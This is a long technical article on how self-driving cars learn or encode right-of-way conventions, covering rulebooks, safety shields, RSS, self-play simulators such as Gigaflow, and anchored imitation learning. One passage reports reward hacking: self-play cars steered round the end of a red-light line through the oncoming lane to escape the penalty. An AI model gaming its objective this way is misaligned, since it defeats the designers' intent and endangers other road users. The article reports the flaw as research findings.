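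The ranking determines whose interests come first. In one nuTonomy planning experiment, researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards a car that was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle travelling the wrong way. Staying in the lane protects the company from liability but results in a faster impact. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should settle such rankings after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

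Engineers can also combine rulebooks with learning by hand-coding the safety rules at the top and letting the car learn lower-ranked rules, or details such as how much room drivers leave when they pass a parked car. According to the paper, this lets a car adapt to local driving culture without compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the data it learns from. That is true only if the top rules cover every serious danger and the car correctly predicts the outcomes it ranks.

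The company's production code used about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals. The paper proves that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook preserves every preference already in it. But if engineers notice a missing rule that belongs higher up, adding it can reverse earlier decisions, so they would have to check the system again.

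### Overriding a learned policy

A shield is a program that lets a learned policy act freely until it is about to do something unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. The method treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings move first and the robot replies, and it computes in advance every state from which the robot can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield then either gives the policy a list of safe actions or replaces an action that would take the robot out of those states. It has to look ahead because a car speeding towards a cliff must brake well before the edge.

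At a four-way stop, for example, a robot's learned policy might select edging forward. The shield allows this only if the robot could still avoid a crash when the other driver responds in the worst way the model allows. The guarantee holds for any policy because the proof depends only on the shield and its model. Engineers could therefore let a car learn local driving habits from recordings and still rule out particular kinds of crash.

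Frequent overrides make the ride jerky and inefficient, since emergency manoeuvres rarely take comfort or speed into account. In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) therefore designed a planner that predicts when its shield might intervene and tries to avoid those situations. They used recorded human trajectories to test it in simulations of overtaking and of an intersection where the human driver might stop, go straight or turn right. On average, it performed at least 16% better than an existing planner that had the same shield but didn't anticipate overrides. Less unexpected braking also makes a car easier for other drivers to predict.

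### Wrong distances and worn brakes

These guarantees depend on the robot accurately detecting what is around it. If a sensor overstates the gap to the stopped car by only 2 metres, a robot that keeps exactly the minimum distance will hit it at 4 m/s. If the sensor misses the car, the robot may not brake at all. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors propose giving a car independent sensing systems that can each detect the same object. If two systems each failed in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But that calculation holds only if their failures are independent, and fog or glare may affect both systems at once.

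*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) presents a method for intersections that carries uncertainty about positions and the other driver's intentions through to the final safety check. That check guarantees that the probability of a collision stays within a limit. Koopman and colleagues had avoided putting probabilities into the RSS equations because doing so could lose much of the benefit of a proof. A limit on probability is a weaker guarantee than a promise of no collision, but it is more realistic given what sensors can do.

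The proofs also assume limits on what cars and people will do. If the road is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 4, its safe distance from the stopped car rises from 39.75 to 71.75 metres. If it doesn't know about the change, it will hit the car at about 11 m/s. Better brakes or tyres on the car ahead can also violate the assumptions. Traffic couldn't flow normally if engineers assumed the worst about everything, because a robot that expects the car ahead might stop instantly has to treat every moving car as a stationary one.

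Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. The car can then keep a short distance from other vehicles in good conditions and a longer one in bad conditions. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

Newer tools for checking rules have similar limits. *MakSafe* (2026) checks whether a car's manoeuvres comply with safety rules, but it assumes that surrounding vehicles keep a constant acceleration. Drivers often break this assumption at junctions by hesitating and then going. A shield likewise guarantees safety only if its model includes the person's actions and the robot sees them accurately.

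### Four cars and the word "reasonable"

Turning the rule of yielding to the right into a formula doesn't settle who goes first when four cars arrive together at an unsigned German intersection and are all going straight on. The formula is satisfied if any one of them goes while the others wait, but also if all four wait forever.

Engineers can write tie-breaking rules, and *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) formalizes several. For example, if two cars arrive opposite each other at the same time and are turning into the same road, the one turning right goes before the one turning left. Engineers could also add a rule that the northernmost of four cars goes first. This would work well among robots with the same software but be useless with people who had never heard of it.

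Stalling is a problem for shields too. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built enforce safety rules, which forbid bad events but don't require good ones, so a car that never moves can satisfy them. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers shields that also preserve requirements for progress. At a busy four-way stop, though, a car can guarantee that it will get through safely only if it assumes that other drivers will sometimes let it. That assumption is about local habits and can't be derived from physics.

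To keep a provably safe car from being too timid, Mobileye's researchers made usefulness one of the aims of RSS, along with agreement with how people interpret the law and ease of verification. A car that merged only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic, so RSS allows a car without priority to merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time. This would have let Google's car nudge its way into the intersection. But RSS doesn't determine when to nudge or how to recognize that another driver is yielding. Mobileye's design leaves both to a separate driving policy, which the researchers propose to train by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

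The law also uses terms without numerical definitions. The duty of care, for example, requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others, and RSS is an interpretation of that duty. Mobileye has argued that explicit rules such as speed limits are easy for an automated car to follow, and that RSS puts implicit rules into digital form. RSS does this by making assumptions about what other road users will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values used in RSS. According to Hasuo, people working on industry standards, notably IEEE 2846, have often advocated RSS.

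The choice of values matters most where drivers can't see each other. A robot pulling out past a building might see only the nearest 45 metres of the main road. If a hidden car could be travelling at any speed, the robot could never safely pull out, so RSS lets it assume that hidden cars stay below a reasonable speed. With the same braking figures as before, a car doing 15 m/s needs 39.75 metres to stop, so the robot may go. At 20 m/s the car would need about 65 metres, and the robot would be pulling out into its path. If the speed limit is 15 m/s but most people on that road drive at 20, the assumed speed needs to be based on how they actually drive.

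## Simulations in which robots learn only from each other

Under Mobileye's written rules, a car still has to work out when to nudge forward and whether another driver is yielding. It might learn this through self-play, because simulated cars that have to share a road may develop their own conventions. Researchers have tested this by rewarding cars mainly for arriving without a crash and then looking for conventions in how they drive.

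### Crowded roads and poor sensors

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, reported an early success. At each time step, every car in their simulator received the reward

*r* = *A* − *C* − *J*/*T* − *D*/*T*

*A* is 1 when the car reaches its destination, *C* is 1 when it first hits something or leaves the road, and both are otherwise 0. *J* measures how sharply the car has just changed its controls, *D* is the fraction of its journey still to go, and *T* is the number of steps in a run. When two cars collide, both lose a point, whoever caused it. The formula includes nothing about lanes, traffic lights or priority.

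These weights discourage waiting. A car that is halfway to its destination loses about 0.05 points by waiting for a tenth of the run. If it crashes, it loses about 2 points, including the point it would have earned for arriving. It therefore scores higher on average by pushing ahead than by waiting whenever the risk of a crash is below about 2.5%.

The cars drove in a more orderly way when the roads were crowded and their sensors were poor. Each car had a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and the researchers deleted a random share of its readings at every step. A lone car ignored traffic signals because it had no other cars to avoid. Cars obeyed the signals more often as their number grew and their sensors got worse, since a car needs the signal less when it can see that a junction is empty and safe to cross on red. Cars also kept to lanes more consistently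 when they lost 25% or 50% of their readings, but losing 75% spoiled the training. When there were few cars, they circled through the intersection as if it were a roundabout, but groups of eight kept to two lanes on the right-hand side.

The cars perceived each signal only as 0, 0.5 or 1. After training, the researchers watched how each policy behaved and then decided which number to call red, yellow or green. The experiment shows that cars can learn to use a signal as a shared cue, but not that they will learn to stop at red. Three numbers can be matched to three colours in six ways, so if all were equally likely, two separately trained groups would agree on all three only one time in six. The faster cars also learned to keep to the right on a one-way highway, whereas in countries that drive on the right, fast traffic normally passes on the left.

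Pal and colleagues measured right-of-way on a map of a real intersection by checking whether cars left in the order they arrived. At the end of training, the cars did so 85.25% of the time, plus or minus 8.9 points. This figure rose during training, as did the share of cars that reached their destinations.

The researchers expected this order because first come, first served minimises the average wait when all cars take equally long to cross, but so does any other order that keeps the junction busy. Suppose three cars arrive one second apart and each needs the junction to itself for four seconds. If they cross in order of arrival, they wait 0, 3 and 6 seconds. If the third car goes before the second, they wait 0, 7 and 2 seconds. The average is 3 seconds either way, so the reward does little to favour order of arrival. The cars may have followed it because the first to arrive is often already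 in the others' way.

The 85% figure may also overstate how often cars gave way. The measure covers any two cars, including one that follows another along the same path, and cars in this experiment could not leave their paths to overtake. The intersection also had signals, so following first come, first served perfectly would have been illegal, because a car that arrives first at a red light has to let later arrivals with a green light go ahead of it.

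### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. The researchers estimated the cost at about $5 per million km, or roughly $8,000 in total. One small neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and it never trained on human driving.

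Gigaflow's reward was more detailed than the one Pal and colleagues used. It included points for reaching destinations and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and reversing. It had no term for yielding. Some of the good behaviour that resulted was therefore in the reward or the map from the start, and some was not:

| Behaviour | What the engineers supplied |
|---|---|
| Driving on the correct side of the road | Lane directions on the map, and a reward for following them |
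| Stopping at red lights | A penalty for crossing the stop line on red |
| Waiting patiently | A small time penalty that pauses while the car is stationary |
| Merging, and crossing junctions without lights | Only the general terms, such as those for progress and collisions |

Which side of the road to drive on is the clearest example of a convention that Gigaflow's cars did not have to discover, because the map showed the direction of traffic. The researchers also mirrored some of the training maps, which turned right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy learned to follow whichever direction the map gave. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid game, populations had to settle on left or right themselves.

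Merging emerged from self-play. In one test, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million training steps, the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only the cars on the right got past. After 100 billion steps every car merged reliably. The cars needed a trillion steps to master a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights.

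It is unclear whether the cars also learned to stop at stop signs without a specific penalty for running them. The policy ran almost no stop signs when the researchers tested it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the only related penalty in the appendix's full list of reward terms is for crossing a stop line at a red light.

Gigaflow's policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 94.7 against 88.3 on CARLA, 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan and 99.2 against 94.3 on Waymax. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five of them.

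We can learn little about right-of-way from these scores. The nuPlan score covers things such as progress, comfort, speed and collisions that the benchmark's criteria attribute to the tested car. It has no separate measure of yielding, and it ignores red lights. In both nuPlan and Waymax, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled the surrounding cars, although the paper describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". An IDM car speeds up towards a target speed and slows down for whatever is ahead of it. In Waymax, it follows the path that a person once drove but brakes according to the formula.

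In a separate test, Gigaflow's cars drove among themselves for an average of 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police. But all the cars in the test were copies of one policy, which the researchers had set to prioritise safety. Copies that all followed a different convention, such as giving way to the last car to arrive, could have done just as well.

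### Sixty-three junctions in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested priority directly. The researchers work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and hope to use a self-play policy in a real car in the city, so they trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Their reward resembled Gigaflow's and had no term for yielding. The map marked stop signs and give-way signs with the same kind of line. The cars could see these lines, but the researchers did not penalise them for crossing, because most of the lines in Tartu belong to give-way signs, where a driver need not stop on an empty road.

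The researchers then set up 63 conflicts at intersections and roundabouts. In each, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a line across it, and they would collide if neither changed speed. None of the cars crashed, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of cases, and the side-road car, which should have given way, yielded in only 41%. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and reran the tests, the outcome changed in one case, in which the side-road car yielded only when the line was hidden.

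The side-road car yielded in about 26 of the 63 conflicts, which is within the range expected if a coin toss had decided each one. The cars in each pair still coordinated, because if each had chosen at random on its own, both would have gone or both would have waited about half the time. Both cars may have responded to their positions and speeds, or one may have slowed slightly and the other taken the opening.

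The cars learned to coordinate without learning the legal convention. In the two-car game, either order of passing is stable. The reward used in Tartu penalises a collision but does not favour the car on the main road, so it did not directly train the cars to follow the order that the law requires. Copies of one network can coordinate without the law because they respond to the same scene in compatible ways.

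A human driver who relies on the signs would sometimes clash with this policy. Suppose they meet at the same 63 junctions and the policy makes the same decisions as before. In the 37 conflicts where the main-road car had yielded, both would wait if the robot were on the main road, and both would go if it were on the side road. If the robot is on each road equally often, each car's payoff in the two-car game averages about −1.9, compared with 2.5 for drivers who share a convention. As before, these payoffs exaggerate the danger.

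Sisask and colleagues suggest that longer training and larger models could help. Their policy was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and was trained on only 57 years of simulated driving. On sets of CARLA routes, it scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. But more training would mainly make coordination more reliable, and the 63 pairs already coordinated without crashing.

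Limiting what the cars can sense might have more effect. The Tartu cars trained with perfect information about nearby vehicles, and Pal and colleagues had found that cars with clear sensors rely less on signals. If buildings sometimes hid the other car, a line on the road would become a useful cue. Even then, the cars could settle on the opposite rule, with the car behind the line going first.

### Stopping for cars but not for signs

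The policy's mistakes in CARLA fit the same pattern. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was at the intersection, or none that the car needed to respond to. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had largely learned to stop for vehicles, and the sign made little difference.

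A driver who rolls through a stop sign on an empty road breaks the law without endangering anyone. The 14% matter more, since failing to yield at a four-way stop caused two of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA.

The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car lost points for crossing it on red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the intersection on red without a penalty. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

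The other 84% seem to result from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. These cars had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counted this as a violation if the car was not yet fully inside the intersection, but the training reward did not. The policy had learned the exact condition in its own reward, so it committed violations under CARLA's slightly different definition.

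Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled the lights in much the same way. They could not explain the difference. They propose an extra penalty for driving through the intersection itself while the light is red, which would make the detour pointless.

A suitable penalty for failing to yield is harder to write, because the researchers had not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car had yielded at a line. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for priority at German intersections is one possible test, since it defines when a car endangers another that has priority. Using it as a reward would mean programming in a rule that self-play was supposed to make unnecessary, though the rule would be used only during training.

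The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the researchers made the pedestrian walk across, the car stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues count the first two responses as yielding, for a total of 85%. But passing behind someone works only if they keep walking. The pedestrians followed fixed paths in training and in the test, so they never hesitated or turned back. A real pedestrian who sees a car heading for the crosswalk may well stop in the middle of the road, in the car's planned path.

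The policy did much better at changing lanes before a turn. It started in the wrong lane in 128 scenarios and turned from the wrong lane in only one of them. However, it often changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn.

### Meeting other kinds of traffic

More self-play does not necessarily prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies for 100 billion steps and periodically tested them in 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. A policy rewarded only for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road caused almost no collisions among cars that had learned the same way. It caused about ten times as many among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and this rate did not improve steadily with more training. Adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap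 between the two collision rates.

The benchmark also gives each policy an overall score out of 100. A policy trained with the simple reward scored 59 among its own kind, 45 among IDM cars and 37 in human replay, a test in which the other road users repeat recorded movements and do not react. In randomly chosen scenes, which involve less negotiation, the score fell less, from 65 among its own kind to 58 among IDM cars.

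This is probably because a car trained among copies of itself can rely on them to make room in particular ways. An IDM car may not make room, and a recorded car won't, which makes replay a harsh test. If the robot enters a junction one second earlier than the person in the recording did, the recorded car may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. A collision in replay is therefore weak evidence that the robot broke a convention.

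Gigaflow made the training population more varied. At the start of each episode, every simulated road user received its own random weights for the reward terms. The main collision penalty, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 3, so some drivers were cautious and others had little incentive to avoid crashing. Each driver had access only to its own weights. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

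In such traffic a car can't assume that the other driver will yield, so it has to watch what the driver does. In one test, Gigaflow's policy turned left when an oncoming car gave way and waited when it kept coming. Distelzweig and colleagues call this approach highly effective, but they note that it needs an enormous amount of training and that the range of weights is difficult to choose. Varied road layouts also seem to help. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), training without any human data on 10,000 maps instead of 10 cut at-fault collisions from 42.8% to 3.2% among IDM cars and from 46.2% to 4.1% in human replay.

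Random reward weights produce drivers with different temperaments but not necessarily different customs. Some care more about comfort and others about collisions, but none is rewarded for yielding to the right or respecting a give-way sign. The Tartu researchers also randomised their reward weights, and their cars still ignored the lines. The method can produce a defensive driver that avoids crashing into people whose conventions it does not know. Such a driver might still hold up traffic by waiting when it has priority, as Google's car did in 2009.

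In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, giving each type its own rewards and way of moving. Their policy scored 67.5 on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult encounters such as jaywalking pedestrians and accident sites. A version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. Practising with pedestrians who react seems to help, which supports the worry about the fixed paths in Tartu.

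Some of the pedestrians' social behavior came from the reward. Pedestrians lost points for walking on the road outside a crosswalk, and a car's collision penalty doubled if it hit a pedestrian. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge from self-play if the simulator and the reward leave them out.

SHRED's driving was also slightly more realistic than Gigaflow's, scoring 0.631 against 0.619 on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. The useful range of scores is narrow, because a policy under which nothing ever moves scores 0.50 and recorded human driving scores about 0.72. The score combines measures such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects, so a policy could raise its score without getting any better at deciding who goes first.

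None of this traffic includes people who learn from meeting the robot. IDM cars follow a formula, and recorded drivers cannot change what they did. Simulated road users that train alongside the policy do adapt, but to a reward that engineers wrote rather than to the habits of a particular city. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so it anchors self-play to a model of human driving. A simulation without people can show that a car brakes in time when someone takes its turn, but not how many drivers will start taking its turn once they notice that it always brakes.

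## Learning conventions from recordings of human driving

Cars that train only among themselves cannot learn which conventions people follow. Recordings of traffic contain that information, and the simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning.

Engineers divide the recordings into short steps, often a tenth of a second long. For each step they note what the driver could observe, such as the car's own speed, the lanes and the nearby vehicles, and they work out the driver's action from how the car moved next. A neural network receives each observation *s* and assigns a probability *π*(*a* | *s*) to every possible action *a*. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as it can, by maximising the sum of log *π*(*a* | *s*) over the recordings.

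A network trained this way reproduces how often people take each action. Suppose seven out of ten drivers roll through a stop sign in the same situation and three stop. If the network rolls through with probability *q*, the log probabilities of the ten drivers' actions add up to 7 log *q* + 3 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 0.7. The same calculation applies to violations and courtesies. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained by imitation followed a British rule about safe speed in only 43.6% of tests on icy roads, because the demonstrations did not always follow it either. The researchers corrected this with feedback based on the rule.

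Matching frequencies also fails when the network can't observe the cue people used. If two cars are standing at a four-way stop, a network that receives only current positions and speeds may be unable to tell which arrived first. The recorded drivers in that position went first half the time, so the network goes half the time. If such a network drove each car, half the time they would either both go or both wait, which the recorded drivers never did.

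### How small errors grow

During training, every observation comes from a recording, whatever action the network predicts, but on the road its actions affect what the car observes next. A car travelling at 10 m/s with its heading wrong by one degree drifts 17 cm sideways a second, or 87 cm in five seconds. Good drivers correct such an error much sooner, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do from there. The network's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the car further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch between training and driving covariate shift.

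*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an example where two versions of a planner started near the edge of the road. The cloned version steered too little and drifted off. The version trained by self-play, which had often been in that position, slowed down and returned to its lane.

Errors can grow in the same way during a negotiation. If a cloned car sets off half a second later than a person would, the other driver may take the delay as an offer and go. The cloned car is then partway into the junction with another car crossing in front of it, a position that perhaps no recorded driver was ever in. Networks also have trouble learning to set off. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that most moments in driving logs show steady lane keeping, and describes cloned models that stop well but can't get going again. At a four-way stop, a car with such a model would lose its turn,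 much as Google's car did in 2009.

A policy can predict people's actions well and still drive badly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. On new recordings, its predicted movements were close to the driver's 87% of the time. When it drove, it reached its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road in 37% of tests. With 30 hours of data, the figures rose to 95% and 67%.

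### Adding a reward to imitation

Researchers at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, tried to fix these problems by adding a reward to the usual imitation objective. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, with a reward that penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The combined objective has the same form as Lerer and Peysakhovich's, but the other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the car could not negotiate with them.

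The researchers ranked scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. In the hardest 1%, plain behaviour cloning failed, by hitting something or leaving the road, in 5.8% of tests. A stronger imitation method, which lets the policy drive in the simulator during training, failed in 4.2%, and reinforcement learning alone failed in 4.3%. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning lowered the failure rate to 2.6%, 38% less than the stronger imitation method. Across all scenes, however, the combination failed slightly more often than the stronger imitation method, in 2.8% of tests against 2.5%, and it covered only 88% of the distance the recorded drivers had.

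The reward covered only safety, so the car could learn traffic rules and courtesies only from the imitation term. Later work still uses the reward for safety and imitation for conventions. The main change since 2022 is that simulators have become fast enough to control the other cars with copies of the policy, so those cars react to what the learning car does. An early attempt to combine self-play with human data in this way ran 140 million steps in five days. Cornelisse and colleagues ran 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

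### Anchored self-play

Their method has two stages. They first clone a policy from a small set of recordings and freeze it. They then train a second policy from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the frozen one, which they call the anchor. Training minimises

*L* = *L*ₛₚ + *λ* · average of Σ *τ*(*a* | *o*) log [*τ*(*a* | *o*) / *π*(*a* | *o*)]

*L*ₛₚ is the ordinary self-play objective, which falls as the policy earns more reward. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or leaving the road. The sum over possible actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities *π* differ from the anchor's probabilities *τ* when both receive the observation *o*. The weight *λ* was 0.075.

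Suppose the anchor waits with probability 0.9 when a gap in traffic is tight, and otherwise goes. A policy that does the same has a divergence of zero. The divergence rises to 0.37 if the policy waits half the time, and to 1.76 if it waits a tenth of the time. The policy can still depart from the anchor where doing so increases its reward enough. Training also compares the policy with the anchor in the situations that the policy's own driving produces, including bad ones, so the policy gets practice at recovering that cloning doesn't provide. Among copies of itself, the anchor cloned from 30 minutes of driving succeeded in 28% of tests, while the policy trained with it succeeded in 97%.

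The main test was human replay:

| Policy | At-fault collisions, 10,000 random scenes | All collisions, same scenes | At-fault collisions, 200 scenes with the most crossing paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Self-play anchored to 30 minutes of driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.7% |

The anchor also made collisions milder. Under self-play alone, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for a policy with an anchor.

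*SPACeR* uses a much larger anchor, a traffic model pretrained on the Waymo recordings that observes every vehicle in the scene. It also swaps *τ* and *π* in the penalty, which affects the habits a policy can pick up. Suppose drivers are evenly split between two habits and the policy adopts one of them 99% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 in the version that Cornelisse and colleagues use and 0.64 in SPACeR's, so SPACeR penalises the policy less for settling on one habit. If 99% of drivers yield and the policy yields only half the time, the divergence is 0.64 in Cornelisse and colleagues' version and 1.61 in SPACeR's, so SPACeR penalises the unusual behaviour more.

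SPACeR scored 0.741 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings. Self-play alone scored 0.710, self-play anchored to a small cloned policy scored 0.716, and the pretrained model itself scored 0.766. A poor anchor was nearly as useful as a good one, since a reference model that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. But the benchmark measures realism as similarity to what one driver did. In one scene, SPACeR's car lost points for legally driving straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park. Where sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy scores better by repeating the collision.

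### What a car can learn from traffic that doesn't react

The fall in at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% could mean that the anchored policy had learned when people expect to go first, or that it had learned to drive at a human pace. The replayed cars left room for the original human driver, so a car that keeps to that driver's timing will usually fit into the same gaps, whether or not it has learned who has priority. Anchored cars did take longer to finish, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for cars trained by self-play alone, and they stayed much closer to where the recorded driver had been at each moment.

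Another experiment supports the second explanation. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed human traffic. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rates in replay, 0.2% to 0.3%, but in traffic made up of their own copies they crashed more often than the self-play policies did. A policy can evidently do very well in replay without learning to negotiate.

For the same reason, tests that replay recorded human driving can make imitation look better than it is. In the benchmark of interactive scenes by Distelzweig and colleagues, an imitation model did about as well as the self-play policy when the other drivers were replayed and could not react. Among simulated cautious drivers who did react, the imitation model scored 10 out of 100 and the self-play policy scored 40.

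The definition of fault ignores priority. A collision counts as at fault if the other vehicle was in front of the tested car and the tested car was moving towards it. The tested car is therefore not at fault if it runs a stop sign and a driver with priority hits it in the side, but it is at fault if it has priority and hits someone who pulls out in front of it. When all collisions count, the anchored policy's advantage shrinks. Its collision rate is 2.0%, against 2.7% for self-play alone, and the margins of error overlap. Its rate of collisions that were not at fault is higher, at 1.3% against 0.6%. Replayed cars may have run into the slower anchored cars from behind, but in some of these collisions the anchored car could have failed to yield.

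The scenes with the most crossing paths come closest to testing right-of-way. In those scenes, the anchored policy was no better than the imitation model at avoiding at-fault collisions, but it reached its goal without a mishap far more often. It also clearly beat self-play alone. In the published videos, anchored cars yield at intersections, keep longer gaps and avoid cutting in. These videos are the most direct evidence that the cars learned something about priority, but they are selected examples and don't show how often the cars behave this way.

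Even a count would need care, because each car's goal is the place where the recorded vehicle was when the clip ended. If a driver was still waiting at a junction then, the goal is before the junction, and the tested car never has to decide who goes first.

In replay, cars can also be marked as failing because they departed from the recording. This accounted for 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified for their combined policy. SPACeR's researchers propose using their own simulated cars as the surrounding traffic, since these brake and make room. They found that planners' scores in this traffic agreed less with their replay scores, especially on collisions, and took this as a sign that reactive traffic removes false alarms. Lower agreement alone can't establish that, because traffic that reacted unrealistically would lower it too.

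### Thirty minutes and an ambulance

The 30 minutes consisted of 200 nine-second clips. If, for example, one clip in a thousand showed an ambulance on a call, 200 random clips would have an 18% chance of including at least one. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, a situation has to occur in about 1.5% of clips. The twenty observations in the grid game only had to show which side of the road to drive on.

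Without such a clip, the anchor treats an ambulance as ordinary traffic, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards driving as normal. More recordings would not help in this experiment, because the policy receives each nearby vehicle's size, position, heading and speed, but not its type. It could not distinguish an ambulance from a van of the same size. It doesn't observe traffic lights or signs either. The anchor also has no memory, so once both cars have stopped at a four-way stop, it would struggle to teach the policy that the car that arrived first goes first.

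More data barely changed the results. With 30 hours of driving instead of 30 minutes, the at-fault rate in random scenes was 0.8% instead of 0.7%, and realism did not improve. The most likely reason is that the anchor mainly supplies things that every clip contains, such as normal speeds and following distances. The test would also barely reflect the effect of rarer conventions. If a convention matters in one scene in a thousand, it matters in ten of the 10,000 test scenes, and crashing in all ten would raise a policy's at-fault rate by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

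Cornelisse and colleagues also copied only the expert drivers of Waymo's vehicles, because the data on other cars were noisier and their drivers might have been worse. This choice probably excludes many traffic violations, along with the local habits that a robot car would have to expect from other drivers.

Training also used human data beyond the 30 minutes of driving. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, equivalent to 125 hours. With the same 30 minutes of driving but only ten scenes for self-play, the at-fault rate was 14%.

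### From Boston to Singapore

A policy trained to imitate drivers in one country may encounter different conventions in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on 3,200 short scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of scenes there, compared with 56% in Boston.

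Some of the failures came from conventions. In one example, a car trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. In another, a car entered an intersection without yielding and caused a collision. But most failures had to do with the roads. In Singapore, the policy trained in Boston left the road in 36% of scenes, often where lanes were narrower than those in its training data, and ran out of time in another 20.5%. It collided with another vehicle in only 3.9%.

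The researchers also tried flipping the map of Singapore so that its traffic kept right, as in Boston. Success rose only from 42% to 44%, so the side of the road explained little of the loss. Flipping the map is also a poor way to handle priority, because a policy that yields to cars on its right on the flipped map would yield to cars on its left on the real road. That is wrong in any country that drives on the left but gives priority to the right.

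Anchored self-play worked. Wang and colleagues used the Boston policy as the anchor and trained on the map of Singapore, with speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of anyone driving there. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. Adding recordings from Singapore brought only a modest further gain. As with Gigaflow, the map included the direction of traffic.

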